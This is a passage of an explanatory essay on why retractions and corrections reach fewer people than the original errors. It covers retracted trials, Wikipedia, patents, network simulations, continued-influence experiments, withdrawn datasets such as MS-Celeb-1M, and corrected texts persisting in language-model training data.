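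Avenell and colleagues did not write to the affected publications' authors, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In September 2016, a journal editor had sent the results of an investigation to the journals that published Sato's trials, but most of those journals had not published the reviews. The study therefore measures what happens when reviewers have to find out for themselves. They could not rely on search services, because by July 2019 only seven of the 12 reports carried a retraction label in both PubMed and Ovid Medline, another search service for medical papers.

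The retracted trials also seem to have influenced what other researchers studied. Eight randomized trials, with 5,154 participants in total, cited Sato's work as part of their justification. The largest gave 2,919 older people B vitamins or a placebo for two years and found no effect on osteoporotic fractures. The researchers wanted to resolve a conflict between one of Sato's trials, which found a large benefit, and two others that found none. Without Sato's paper, there would have been no conflict. But they also said the earlier results might not apply to older people in general, so they might well have run the trial anyway.

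Avenell and colleagues also found no independent trials of bisphosphonates, a common type of osteoporosis drug, in the kinds of patients Sato claimed to have studied. They suggest his apparently strong results discouraged other researchers from testing the drugs. This would be more harmful than a wasted trial, and citation counts would not reveal it.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so researchers can date a correction to the minute. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations to retracted papers on the English site. In 336 cases, the text mentioned the retraction when an editor added the citation. The other 845 citations needed correction. Editors added 608 of them before the paper was retracted and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction.

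By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning in the text for 103. The remaining 278 had neither been removed nor given a warning. Shi and colleagues measured the delay from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page, using a method that allows for citations still awaiting correction. The median was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. This somewhat overstates the editors' delay because it leaves out 83 citations they had dealt with before the official retraction.

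The median delay was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 (more than seven years) in the life sciences.

Shi and colleagues find the slow pace in health surprising, because an organized group of volunteers looks after Wikipedia's medical pages. They attribute it to what they call "maintenance debt", not to medical editors choosing worse sources. Journals often retract a paper long after an editor has cited it, and volunteers can't keep rechecking every source they once accepted, so the backlog grows.

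It is plausible that late retractions are the main problem, but the evidence is mixed. If they were, papers that took longer to be retracted should also take longer to correct on Wikipedia, and Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant link (p = 0.063). A backlog also doesn't explain the 237 citations that editors added after the retraction. Shi and colleagues suspect that these editors worked from saved copies or took references from other articles, without visiting the journal's page.

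RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against the Retraction Watch database and flags retracted papers in the reference list. Editors corrected flagged citations at 2.3 times the rate of otherwise similar unflagged ones. The number of people who had edited a page made no clear difference. This suggests that many editors are willing to fix a citation once they know the paper was retracted, although the study is observational and the bot may have reached the easier cases first.

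Shi and colleagues did not count the flag alone as a correction. They required a change visible in the main text, so a reader who checked the references might have found a warning much earlier than the medians imply.

In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, a Wikipedia researcher, took a milder view, noting that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Shi replied that retractions are rare everywhere, so a low percentage doesn't show that editors avoid bad science. A fairer test is whether Wikipedia cites a larger share of retracted papers than of others. In the health sciences, it cited 2.2% of retracted papers and 0.64% of unretracted ones. This difference makes the low overall percentage less reassuring, though it doesn't show that editors prefer bad papers, since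 surprising results attract both citations and scrutiny.

Pages that cited a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction in the text had received more than 250 million views. Most of those visitors probably never read the sentence that cited the paper, and the page histories don't record how the rest used it.

### Patents and policy documents

Researchers found 401 US patents that cite retracted papers, according to a 2026 preprint described in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. That is about 0.3% of the 136,162 patents in which they found a citation to a scientific paper. In 195 cases, the retraction seems to have come before the patent application, so the applicant could have known about it. In another 92, it came while the patent office was examining the application, and in 114, it came after the office granted the patent.

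US patent applicants have to disclose earlier work that could bear on whether their invention is new, and a retracted paper can still show that somebody else described the idea first. Some of the 195 patent citations may therefore be proper. A citation in a patent for an invention that depends on the retracted result would be much more worrying, but the count doesn't separate the two kinds.

Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, searched three databases and found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted research, a rate similar to some estimates for ordinary research. The 2.3% includes papers cited before anyone knew of a problem, so this similarity doesn't show that retractions are useless. Positive citations were twice as common as negative ones and often came after the retraction. Papers retracted because of errors were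 more likely to appear in policy documents than those retracted for reasons that left the findings intact.

Malkov and colleagues categorized the citations, interviewed people who had written the documents, and concluded that some types of policy organization seem better than others at spotting problematic research. The interviews were sensible because a favorable citation alone doesn't show whether the research persuaded a policymaker or was cited to support a decision already made. But a report's writer may not know what persuaded the minister who read it, and the minister may not remember years later.

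## Models and experiments on why corrections reach fewer people than errors

People keep relying on withdrawn findings mainly because they never hear about the withdrawal, or because they hear about it but go on reasoning from the finding. A citation that doesn't mention the retraction doesn't show which of these happened. Computer simulations help explain why some people never hear about a withdrawal, and psychologists have run experiments on people who hear about one but don't fully revise their beliefs.

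### How a retraction spreads through a network

LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (2021), simulated a population in which one person starts with a false claim, another starts with its retraction, and everybody else has heard neither. In each round, the program picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts:

- If one believes the claim and the other has heard nothing, the second person now believes it too.
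- If one believes the claim and the other knows about the retraction, the believer accepts the retraction.
- If one knows about the retraction and the other has heard nothing, nothing happens.

The last rule reflects an assumption that people share what is relevant, and a retraction mostly interests those who have heard the original claim. Everyone who hears the retraction accepts it at once, so the results don't depend on people refusing to believe it.

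These rules give the claim a large head start. In a population of 100 where anybody can meet anybody, 98 of the 4,950 possible pairs would spread the claim at first, and only one would spread the retraction. In populations of 1,000, an average of about 90% of people believed the claim at its peak. But if people never stop sharing, the retraction eventually reaches every believer.

A retraction can fail to reach everyone if people lose interest in sharing it. LaCroix and colleagues modeled this by having each person share news for a limited number of rounds after hearing it. In a population of 100, the retraction still replaced the claim when the limit was 400 rounds. With 200 or 300 rounds, some people never stopped believing the claim, because everybody had stopped sharing the retraction before it reached them. With 75 or 100, the retraction didn't spread at all, and with 25, the claim didn't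 spread either.

The researchers also varied when the retraction arrived. With a 200-round limit, a later retraction left fewer believers at the end, because more people already believed the claim and so more pairs could spread the retraction. If all 99 other people already believe the claim, 99 pairs can spread the retraction, and the first person to know about it has a 98% chance of passing it on within 200 rounds. If only one other person believed the claim throughout, only one pair could spread the retraction, and the chance would be 4%.

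This is a poor argument for waiting, because a delay also meant that more people believed the claim at some point, and the final count doesn't include anything they did while they believed it. Kühberger and colleagues' citation data also give no sign that waiting helps, because early retractions reduced citations by at least as large a proportion as later ones.

The simulation suggests that a retraction should spread more easily when the finding is well known. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested this with 5,256 retracted papers. They matched each one with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations up to the year of the retraction. The most-cited papers lost the most citations, but this was almost inevitable because they had more to lose. Proportional loss is a fairer test and gives weaker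 support. Among papers cited before retraction, it grew with the number of earlier citations, but the only significant difference was between papers with 1 to 8 citations and those with more than 30. Retractions of well-cited papers also got more attention online. Memon and colleagues conclude that publishers may need to work harder to publicize retractions of obscure papers.

It also matters who issues the retraction. LaCroix and colleagues tested networks of close-knit groups with a few long-distance links. Fewer people ended up believing the claim when its original source retracted it than when a random person did, because the retraction could follow the same routes as the claim. They found a similar advantage in networks with a few very well-connected people, but there they compared a central founder with the newest arrival, so some of the advantage came from the founder having more contacts.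 By this logic, OpenAI was well placed to retract its own advice about SWE-Bench Pro, while outsiders who find errors in a benchmark may struggle to reach its users.

The simulation by LaCroix and colleagues has no journals, databases or search engines that reach many people at once. They suggest adding a source that keeps telling everyone about the retraction, which should eventually eliminate the false belief. RetractionBot does something similar for Wikipedia's editors.

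### Word of mouth and direct notice

This invented example shows how quickly a correction can fall behind. One person tells three others about a finding, each of them tells three new people, and each of those tells three more. When the finding turns out to be wrong, the correction starts with the same person but passes along only half of the links.

| Round | People who hear the claim | People who hear the correction, on average |
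|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 1 |
| First | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second | 9 | 2.25 |
| Third | 27 | 3.4 |
| Total | 40 | About 8 |

If people pass the correction along only half the links, it reaches only a fifth of them, because each break cuts off everyone further along. Someone in the third round has a one-in-eight chance of hearing it. If the source instead writes directly to all 40 people and 80% read the message, it reaches 32. To reach as many by word of mouth, people would have to pass the correction along more than 90% of the links.

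Knowing whom to notify of a correction is difficult. A journal can find the researchers who cited a paper, but not everyone who read it, and the host of a public dataset may have no list of the people who downloaded it.

### Remembering the correction but using the error

LaCroix and colleagues assume that everyone who hears a retraction accepts it and stops using the claim. But psychologists have found that people often remember a correction and still reason from the claim it corrected. They call this the continued influence effect. The best-known study of it is a 1994 article by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, who adapted a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had used in 1988.

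In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a series of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, which they could not reread. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction immediately afterward, stating that the closet had been empty, and the other read it six messages later. The third group, the control, learned from the start that the closet was empty. After a ten-minute distraction, all three groups answered factual questions and then questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

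Students who read the correction right after the error made an average of 3.5 references to the paint or gas as if it had been there, and those who read it later made 2.7. The control group averaged 1.0, since some people guess paint or gas unprompted. Over 90% of the students in the two correction groups recalled the correction, and leaving out those who didn't recall it didn't change the pattern, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Correcting the error immediately didn't help significantly, even though it gave students little time to build on the false fact. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people can draw new inferences from a fact after learning that it is false.

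The students might not have stood by the error if somebody had challenged them. In the first experiment of *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert found that 64.5% of students made at least one direct, unqualified reference to the paint or gas, but only 13.1% blamed them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. The students seem to have used the false fact mainly when they needed to explain something and had no better explanation.

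The second experiment tested this idea by offering some students another explanation. The figures are the average number of inferences based on the paint and gas:

| What students read | Inferences |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 |

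The correction alone had almost no effect, but adding an explanation closed about three quarters of the gap between students who read only the correction and students who never read the error. This was true even though fewer of the students given the explanation recalled the correction (75% against 95%). They still directly mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others, so the explanation didn't completely remove the error's influence.

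Later researchers have mostly found the same thing. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) report that a replacement explanation reduced the effect in all three studies, but eliminated it only when the correction also named the false claim, and then only under some conditions. Other details of presentation may matter less. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared several correction formats in four experiments and found that the choice of format made a limited difference.

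One explanation for the continued influence effect is that people build an account of an event as they read and don't fully revise it after a correction. Another is that they store both the error and the correction but recall only the error when they need an answer. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested these explanations with 435 people, who read a news report whose sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. A source's credibility changed people's later judgments only if they learned about it before reading the statement. This supports the first explanation, although that explanation didn't account for all the results. It also suggests that a notice should begin by saying who issued it.

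### How large the effect is

Researchers measure a correction effect and a persistence effect, which are easy to confuse. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 30 out of 100 if they have never seen it, 70 after reading it, and 50 after reading a correction. The correction effect is the 20 points that the correction removed, and the persistence effect is the 20 points that remain above the baseline of 30.

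In a 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science, Chan and Albarracín counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then averaged them. In the invented example, the result would be zero. Their actual average was 0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that the null result came from combining two different effects. Simmons separated them in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025) and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39.

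Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, defend their method. Zero on their scale means that correction and persistence are equally strong, and they say they never suggested that corrections do nothing. They put the correction effect alone at 0.39. Their definition is coherent, but most readers would want to know whether a correction helps. It does help, and on Simmons's figures it removes a little over half of the error's influence. This estimate is rough because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and Simmons warns against citing either average when the studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that weak results for both effects go unpublished, so both may be overstated.

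Other estimates of how much influence an error keeps after correction vary widely. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and others, gives 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The effect may also depend on the subject. In *Did he or didn't he?*, only one of three experiments on impressions of a person found any continued influence, and it was small.

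Corrections probably work less well outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between correction and belief for misinformation that researchers had invented, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation.

The 2023 meta-analysis also needed a correction, because Chan and Albarracín had miscoded effect sizes. The correction lowered the overall average effect from 0.19 to 0.11 but left their main conclusions unchanged. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers citing the study had used it to claim that corrections barely work. Chan and Albarracín reread the same papers and counted six, so such counts can depend heavily on who reads the papers.

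### Tracing what depended on a finding

Researchers and companies don't have to rely on memory, because they can write down their reasons. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that stores each conclusion together with the reasons for it. When somebody withdraws a premise, the program finds everything that depended on it and stops accepting any conclusion that has no other valid support. For example, a company might record:

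1. The model can fix software bugs. (Reasons: its score on test A; separately, a trial at the company.)
2. The model is better than its rival. (Reason: both models' scores on test A.)
3. The company should switch to the model. (Reason: line 2.)

If test A turns out to be faulty, line 2 loses its only support. Line 3 then loses its support too, although it never mentions the test. The trial still supports line 1. The model may be better than its rival, but the company no longer has a reason to think so.

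The program should keep line 1 only if its two reasons are independent. If the company took its trial tasks from test A, the program should recheck line 1 as well. It also has to reject circular support, in which two claims are each other's only justification.

Scientific evidence is often harder to handle because a conclusion can lose only part of its support, as when a journal retracts one of the trials in a meta-analysis. People also have to record their reasons. Avenell and colleagues could trace Japan's advice on vitamin K because the guideline summary cited the meta-analysis behind it.

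### Choosing a remedy

People who haven't heard about a withdrawal need a notice that reaches them, preferably from the original source, or a warning wherever they look up the finding. People who know about the withdrawal but haven't changed their view need something to replace the finding, such as a corrected result or a better test, and a list of the conclusions that depended on it. Sending them the same notice again is unlikely to help much.

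The number of people who change their conclusions is the number who hear the correction multiplied by the share it persuades. In the invented example, word of mouth reaches 8 of the 40 people, so if half of those who hear the correction are persuaded, 4 change their conclusions. A better explanation that persuades everyone who hears it would raise this to 8. Direct notice would reach 32 people, so 16 would change their conclusions with the original explanation and 32 with the better one. When few people have heard the correction, reaching more of them does more good than improving the explanation.

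The results for RetractionBot and the Wakefield paper suggest that a large part of the problem in science is that people don't hear about corrections, although neither result is conclusive. Trials that notify some authors and not others test this more directly. With language models, experimenters can rule out this cause by showing a model both the original text and its correction.

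## Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

In April 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos from the internet for training face recognition systems. The people in the photos had not consented, and despite the dataset's name, many were fairly ordinary citizens. The same month, the creators of DukeMTMC took down their footage of people walking around Duke University's campus, which developers used to test software that follows a person from one camera to another. When they took the datasets down, neither Microsoft nor DukeMTMC's creators told people to stop using existing copies, and papers published in 2020 used the two datasets, or data derived from them, hundreds of times.

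### How often papers used the data after the takedowns

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, listed 54 face and person recognition datasets and chose three to study. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were the most cited of the listed datasets whose creators had withdrawn them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, came out in 2007, and its creators have never withdrawn it. The researchers included it to see how a dataset's use changes over a long period.

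Some papers cite only the derived dataset they used, so Peng and colleagues searched the citing papers for the names of derived datasets and models, then collected the papers that cited those too. This gave them 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Peng read a sample of 946, including about 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset, and recorded which data each paper had used. Just over half of the sampled papers for the two withdrawn datasets had used the data or something derived from it, and the rest had only cited it.

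In the sample, papers published in 2020 used the withdrawn data in these ways:

| Source of the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Pre-trained model | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

A pre-trained model is one that someone has trained and shared for others to use or adapt. The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so scaling up its totals gives estimates of about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. The true numbers are probably higher, since Peng and colleagues could not find every derived dataset and did not count use outside published research.

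One derived dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 DukeMTMC uses. It contains images of individual people cropped from the Duke footage and was still available for download. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, found a similar pattern in an earlier count, in which at least 116 of the 135 papers it identified had used data from derived datasets.

Like raw counts of citations after retraction, these figures don't measure how much the takedowns reduced use. The takedowns stopped some people, at least for a while. On Reddit, a student whose thesis was about recognizing people across cameras wrote that they were "stuck" because DukeMTMC was unavailable, and two other people asked for the dataset or an alternative.

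### Copies, derived datasets and trained models

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Microsoft's license prohibited redistribution, but the license disappeared along with the dataset's website.

Derived datasets are harder to trace because they have their own names and websites, and researchers often don't make clear which version they used. Peng and colleagues quote a paper that names DukeMTMC as its dataset but gives image counts that exactly match DukeMTMC-ReID. None of the 38 datasets they examined had a DOI or similar identifier.

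Models trained on a withdrawn dataset can stay in use because deleting the photos doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the takedown. Only three of the 21 repeated the original restriction to noncommercial use, so a company could download a model from one of the others without learning of the restriction.

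Many users also had no way of finding out why the data had been withdrawn. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized in the student newspaper for breaking the university's rules on research with people, but the dataset's website went offline without explanation. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which makes the removal sound routine.

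Luccioni and colleagues compared these two cases with four others. HRT Transgender, a set of links to YouTube videos, also disappeared from its website without explanation. MegaFace, another face dataset, had according to its website met its goals and would be a burden to maintain. That announcement came shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested the dataset might break a privacy law. The creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, removed more than 600,000 images in potentially offensive categories and kept the rest.

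Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) shows that Papers with Code, a site that listed datasets, added a warning not to use it. But Luccioni and colleagues report that Tiny Images was still widely circulated and used. Two popular datasets based on it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also stayed available, and users had to work out for themselves whether the objections to Tiny Images applied to those datasets. Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report for every takedown to answer such questions.

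Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in Peng and colleagues' earlier study, and concluded that use of withdrawn datasets was declining. A difference in method could explain the whole drop. Peng and colleagues looked for models of types that developers commonly train on MS-Celeb-1M. Chen and colleagues searched Google for the dataset's name and the word "GitHub", which could easily miss a project that offers a trained model without prominently naming its training data.

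Chen and colleagues also checked popular machine-learning projects on GitHub. Of the 116 projects that listed their datasets, six (about 5%) used a withdrawn one. Another 147 projects did not list theirs.

### Unethical data and wrong data

Research that uses a dataset after its withdrawal can still be reliable. If a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M recognized 95% of the faces in a separate, sound test, the lack of consent for the training photos is no reason to doubt that result. The privacy of the people in the photos and the risk of a lawsuit may be good reasons not to use the data, though.

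If the creators withdraw a dataset because its labels are wrong, accuracy figures measured on it are in doubt. A model tested on wrong labels gets credit for repeating the errors and loses marks for correct answers. A model trained on them may learn the errors and repeat them in other uses.

The reason for a withdrawal also determines whether a derived dataset is safe to use. Five of the datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M were cleaned versions with mislabeled photos removed. Cleaning can correct factual errors, but the people in the remaining photos still haven't consented.

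The German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford study found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers could switch to the cleaned version, but it could not change the models they had already trained on the original.

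Taking down a dataset for ethical reasons can make earlier results harder to check, because other researchers can no longer get the data legitimately. Peng and colleagues note this conflict between protecting people and keeping a record. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose criticism of ImageNet preceded its cleanup, have argued that researchers need some way to study datasets that shaped systems in everyday use.

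### The autism photos

Some datasets are both unethical and inaccurate. In 2019, a retired engineer named Gerald Piosenka uploaded more than 2,900 photos of children's faces to Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning data. He had labeled half of the children autistic and half not. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, at least 90 publications cite a version of this dataset. The Springer Nature papers among them describe attempts to train neural networks to tell the two groups apart.

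Nobody can confirm the labels, because the dataset doesn't identify the children. The photos of autistic children came from websites about autism, and the others came from elsewhere on the internet. A network could therefore score well by detecting differences between the two sets of photos, such as lighting or image quality, without learning anything about autism. The families probably hadn't agreed to this use of the photos.

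Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other Kaggle users posted copies. One copy had grown to 3,374 images, according to Smut Clyde's *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (2026), a satirical blog post about dubious research. In 2023, *Heliyon* published a paper that used this enlarged copy. When the journal later asked the authors about the missing diagnoses and consent, they said they had not known of these concerns. *PLOS One* published two papers based on the photos as late as 2025 and retracted both that December.

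Springer Nature began retracting its papers in November 2025, about three and a half years after Kaggle removed the dataset. It had found the dataset the month before while investigating two separate papers, and then searched its publications for others that had used any version. It planned 38 retractions and alerted other publishers. By March 2026, most of the 38 were complete, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had issued expressions of concern about 25 articles, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Several papers from other publishers were still available and had not been retracted.

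The unreliable labels would have justified ordinary retractions, but Springer Nature also decided to take down the full text of 37 of the 38 publications because the data were sensitive.

Kaggle took down one copy of the photos, for a stated reason unrelated to whether the labels were right. Springer Nature looked for papers that depended on the dataset, including those that had used copies. This search was much more effective, but a publisher can only do it for its own papers. After The Transmitter contacted Google and Piosenka for comment, the remaining copies it had asked about disappeared from Kaggle.

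### Health data of unknown origin

Two other Kaggle datasets, the Stroke Prediction Dataset and the Diabetes Prediction Dataset, contain what look like patient records. A 2026 preprint by Alexander Gibson and three colleagues examined models built on them to predict who will have a stroke or develop diabetes. Smut Clyde quotes the preprint's finding that the models' authors came from 32 countries.

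Smut Clyde calls the records made up. A June 2026 retraction notice says only that the datasets' "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed", and the editors lost confidence in a model trained and validated on them for that reason. If nobody knows whether the patients existed, a high accuracy score on their records gives a doctor no reason to trust the model's prediction for a real patient.

The problem would matter much more if hospitals were using these models. Smut Clyde jokes that literature reviews are already turning such work into clinical guidelines, but doesn't name one. The joke therefore isn't evidence that any model has reached patients.

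A dataset can also be sound for one purpose and useless for another. Smut Clyde describes a collection of 1,024 "stroke faces" that its creator gathered from Google Images for an experiment in generating pictures. It included celebrities, drawings and a crying infant. Researchers nevertheless used it in a paper on detecting strokes. *Scientific Reports* has since added a note to the paper saying that concerns about it are under investigation.

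The use of such datasets is hard to trace because papers sometimes name the wrong source. In another of Smut Clyde's examples, a 2022 paper on diabetic eye disease named a Kaggle competition as the source of its images, but the sample images it printed came from a 2012 clinical article. The journal credited the clinical article in a correction two years later. A search for papers that used either source could easily have misclassified this one.

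### Corrected data alongside the original

Even when somebody publishes a corrected dataset, researchers may keep using the faulty one. German Credit, a 1994 dataset of bank customers, is a common test for software that predicts who is a good credit risk. Longjohn and colleagues report that the documentation mixes up or wrongly describes the codes for eight of its variables. For housing, the codes mean:

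| Code | Documentation | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rents | Lives rent-free |
| 2 | Owns | Rents |
| 3 | Lives rent-free | Owns |

The statistician Ulrike Groemping tracked down the papers that described the original data and published a corrected version in 2019. Researchers have continued to use the 1994 version widely.

The harm depends on what researchers use the dataset for. A program that treats the housing codes as arbitrary labels makes the same predictions even if the documentation mislabels them, so this error need not affect its accuracy score. But a researcher who finds that customers with code 1 are bad risks might wrongly conclude that banks should be wary of renters, when code 1 refers to a different group.

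Different versions of a dataset can also circulate under the same name. Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers that researchers use to test classification methods, has several versions that differ in the measurements of a few flowers. Longjohn and colleagues point out that scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. One flower changes a score by only about 0.7 percentage points, but that could be enough to reverse the order of two methods with similar scores.

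CoNLL-03 tests whether software can pick out the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. Rueda and colleagues published a corrected test set in 2024, after others had made their own corrections, but the original remains the standard. A researcher who switches to the corrected labels can no longer compare a new score directly with two decades of old ones, so each researcher has good reason to keep using the original. Researchers could avoid this problem by scoring the same output against both sets of labels, which would take almost no extra work.

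## Retracted work in training data and in the answers of language models

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July. A language model trained only on text up to May could have learned the recommendation but not the retraction. A later model could miss the retraction too, because OpenAI published it on a separate page and a training corpus may store the two pages as unrelated documents.

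Nobody seems to have traced a withdrawn AI evaluation from a training corpus to a model's answer and then to a decision. The closest evidence concerns scientific papers, laws and technical standards, because researchers can compare published lists of corrections with the text in a corpus.

### How a corpus loses the notice

Copies of a paper saved before its retraction have no retraction notice, and authors may have posted other copies on preprint servers or their own websites. A developer who collects these copies for training stores each one as a block of text. If the corpus has no field for retraction status, the developer has to check every paper against an outside list to find the retracted ones.

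In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public training datasets for officially corrected or retracted text. One was peS2o, the scientific part of the open training corpus Dolma. Gracia estimated that peS2o contained about 12,200 of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, or about one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The retractions were already public when the corpus was released in 2023.

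Not all of these papers contain false findings. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers and falsified or fabricated data for 7%, but they cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

Gracia's highest figure comes from EU law. When an official text contains a mistake, the EU publishes a corrigendum with the right wording and leaves the original unchanged. EurlexResources, a dataset for training legal models, contains the acts as first published. Gracia could test 2,082 corrections against it, and the dataset still had the error in 1,989 cases (95.5%).

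The collection seems to contain no corrigenda, so this figure is expected and is weak evidence of how widely the errors have spread. They are much rarer on the open web. Gracia searched FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, for 1,764 errors and found copies of at least 124 (7%). Of these, 113 were on websites that the EU doesn't run and so can't correct.

Many of the errors are also minor. In a random sample of 100 from the legal dataset, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves only 20. In one of the serious cases, the original French text of a directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and the corrected text requires at least two.

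Gracia searched a sample of FineWeb, another web collection, for 2,321 verified errors in internet standards. The sample contained copies of 60 of them, but the corrected wording for only two of those 60. This result is fragile, because a stricter rule about dates left only two errors in the count.

Retracted findings can also enter a corpus through newer papers. Gracia used OpenAlex, a free catalog, to check citations to 397 randomly chosen retracted papers, and 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 as retracted, so a developer should be able to remove retracted papers fairly easily, but the papers that repeat their findings would remain.

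Gracia registered each step in advance and reported what went wrong, including six failed checks of the methods. The original rule for finding errors in the legal dataset got only 24 of 30 test cases right. The 95.5% therefore depends on a revised rule, which got 30 of 30 new cases right. The rule for matching retracted papers got 25 of 30 right, and Gracia then measured its accuracy on 150 more cases to adjust the total.

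Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did all the reading and classifying. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the severity judgments, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead. A law student checked the published examples and a few other items. Gracia has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops knowledge tools for businesses and has filed patent applications. The counts of matching text are still fairly convincing because others can repeat them with the published data, but the severity judgments are weaker.

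### What models answered about corrected laws

Gracia also tested five models, with no documents to consult, on 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected laws. The models gave neither version in 167 of their 295 answers and said they didn't know in only one. The other 127 answers gave one of the two versions, and 57 of these (45%) gave the erroneous one.

This doesn't show that the models had learned the errors. A model that picked one of the two versions at random would be wrong about half the time, which is within the uncertainty range for the 45% (31% to 60%). Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

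For the second test, Gracia showed the models both passages and asked which one was correct and applied:

| What the models saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| Both passages, unlabeled | 53% |
| Both passages and the name of the act | 53% |
| Both passages, with dates and one labeled as a corrigendum | 93% |

Without labels, the four larger models chose whichever passage came second 82% to 95% of the time. With labels, they chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose it only 65% of the time.

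The labeled version was easy because the label gave the answer. The result still suggests that the larger models mainly lacked information about which text applied. The models seem to have done better than the students in the warehouse-fire experiments, but those students also rarely relied on the error when asked a direct question, as Gracia's was. A model might still use the old text in a longer task, such as drafting a contract.

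Gracia also tried to link the errors in a dataset to a model's preferences. One legal model had trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources. Gracia predicted that, if this model had learned the errors, it would rate the erroneous wording as more likely than the corrected wording at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model it was built from. On 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model rated the erroneous wording as more likely 53.0% of the time, and the general model did so 54.6% of the time. Gracia found errors in both the data and the answers, but no evidence that the errors in the data caused those in the answers, or the reverse.

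### Asking models about retracted papers

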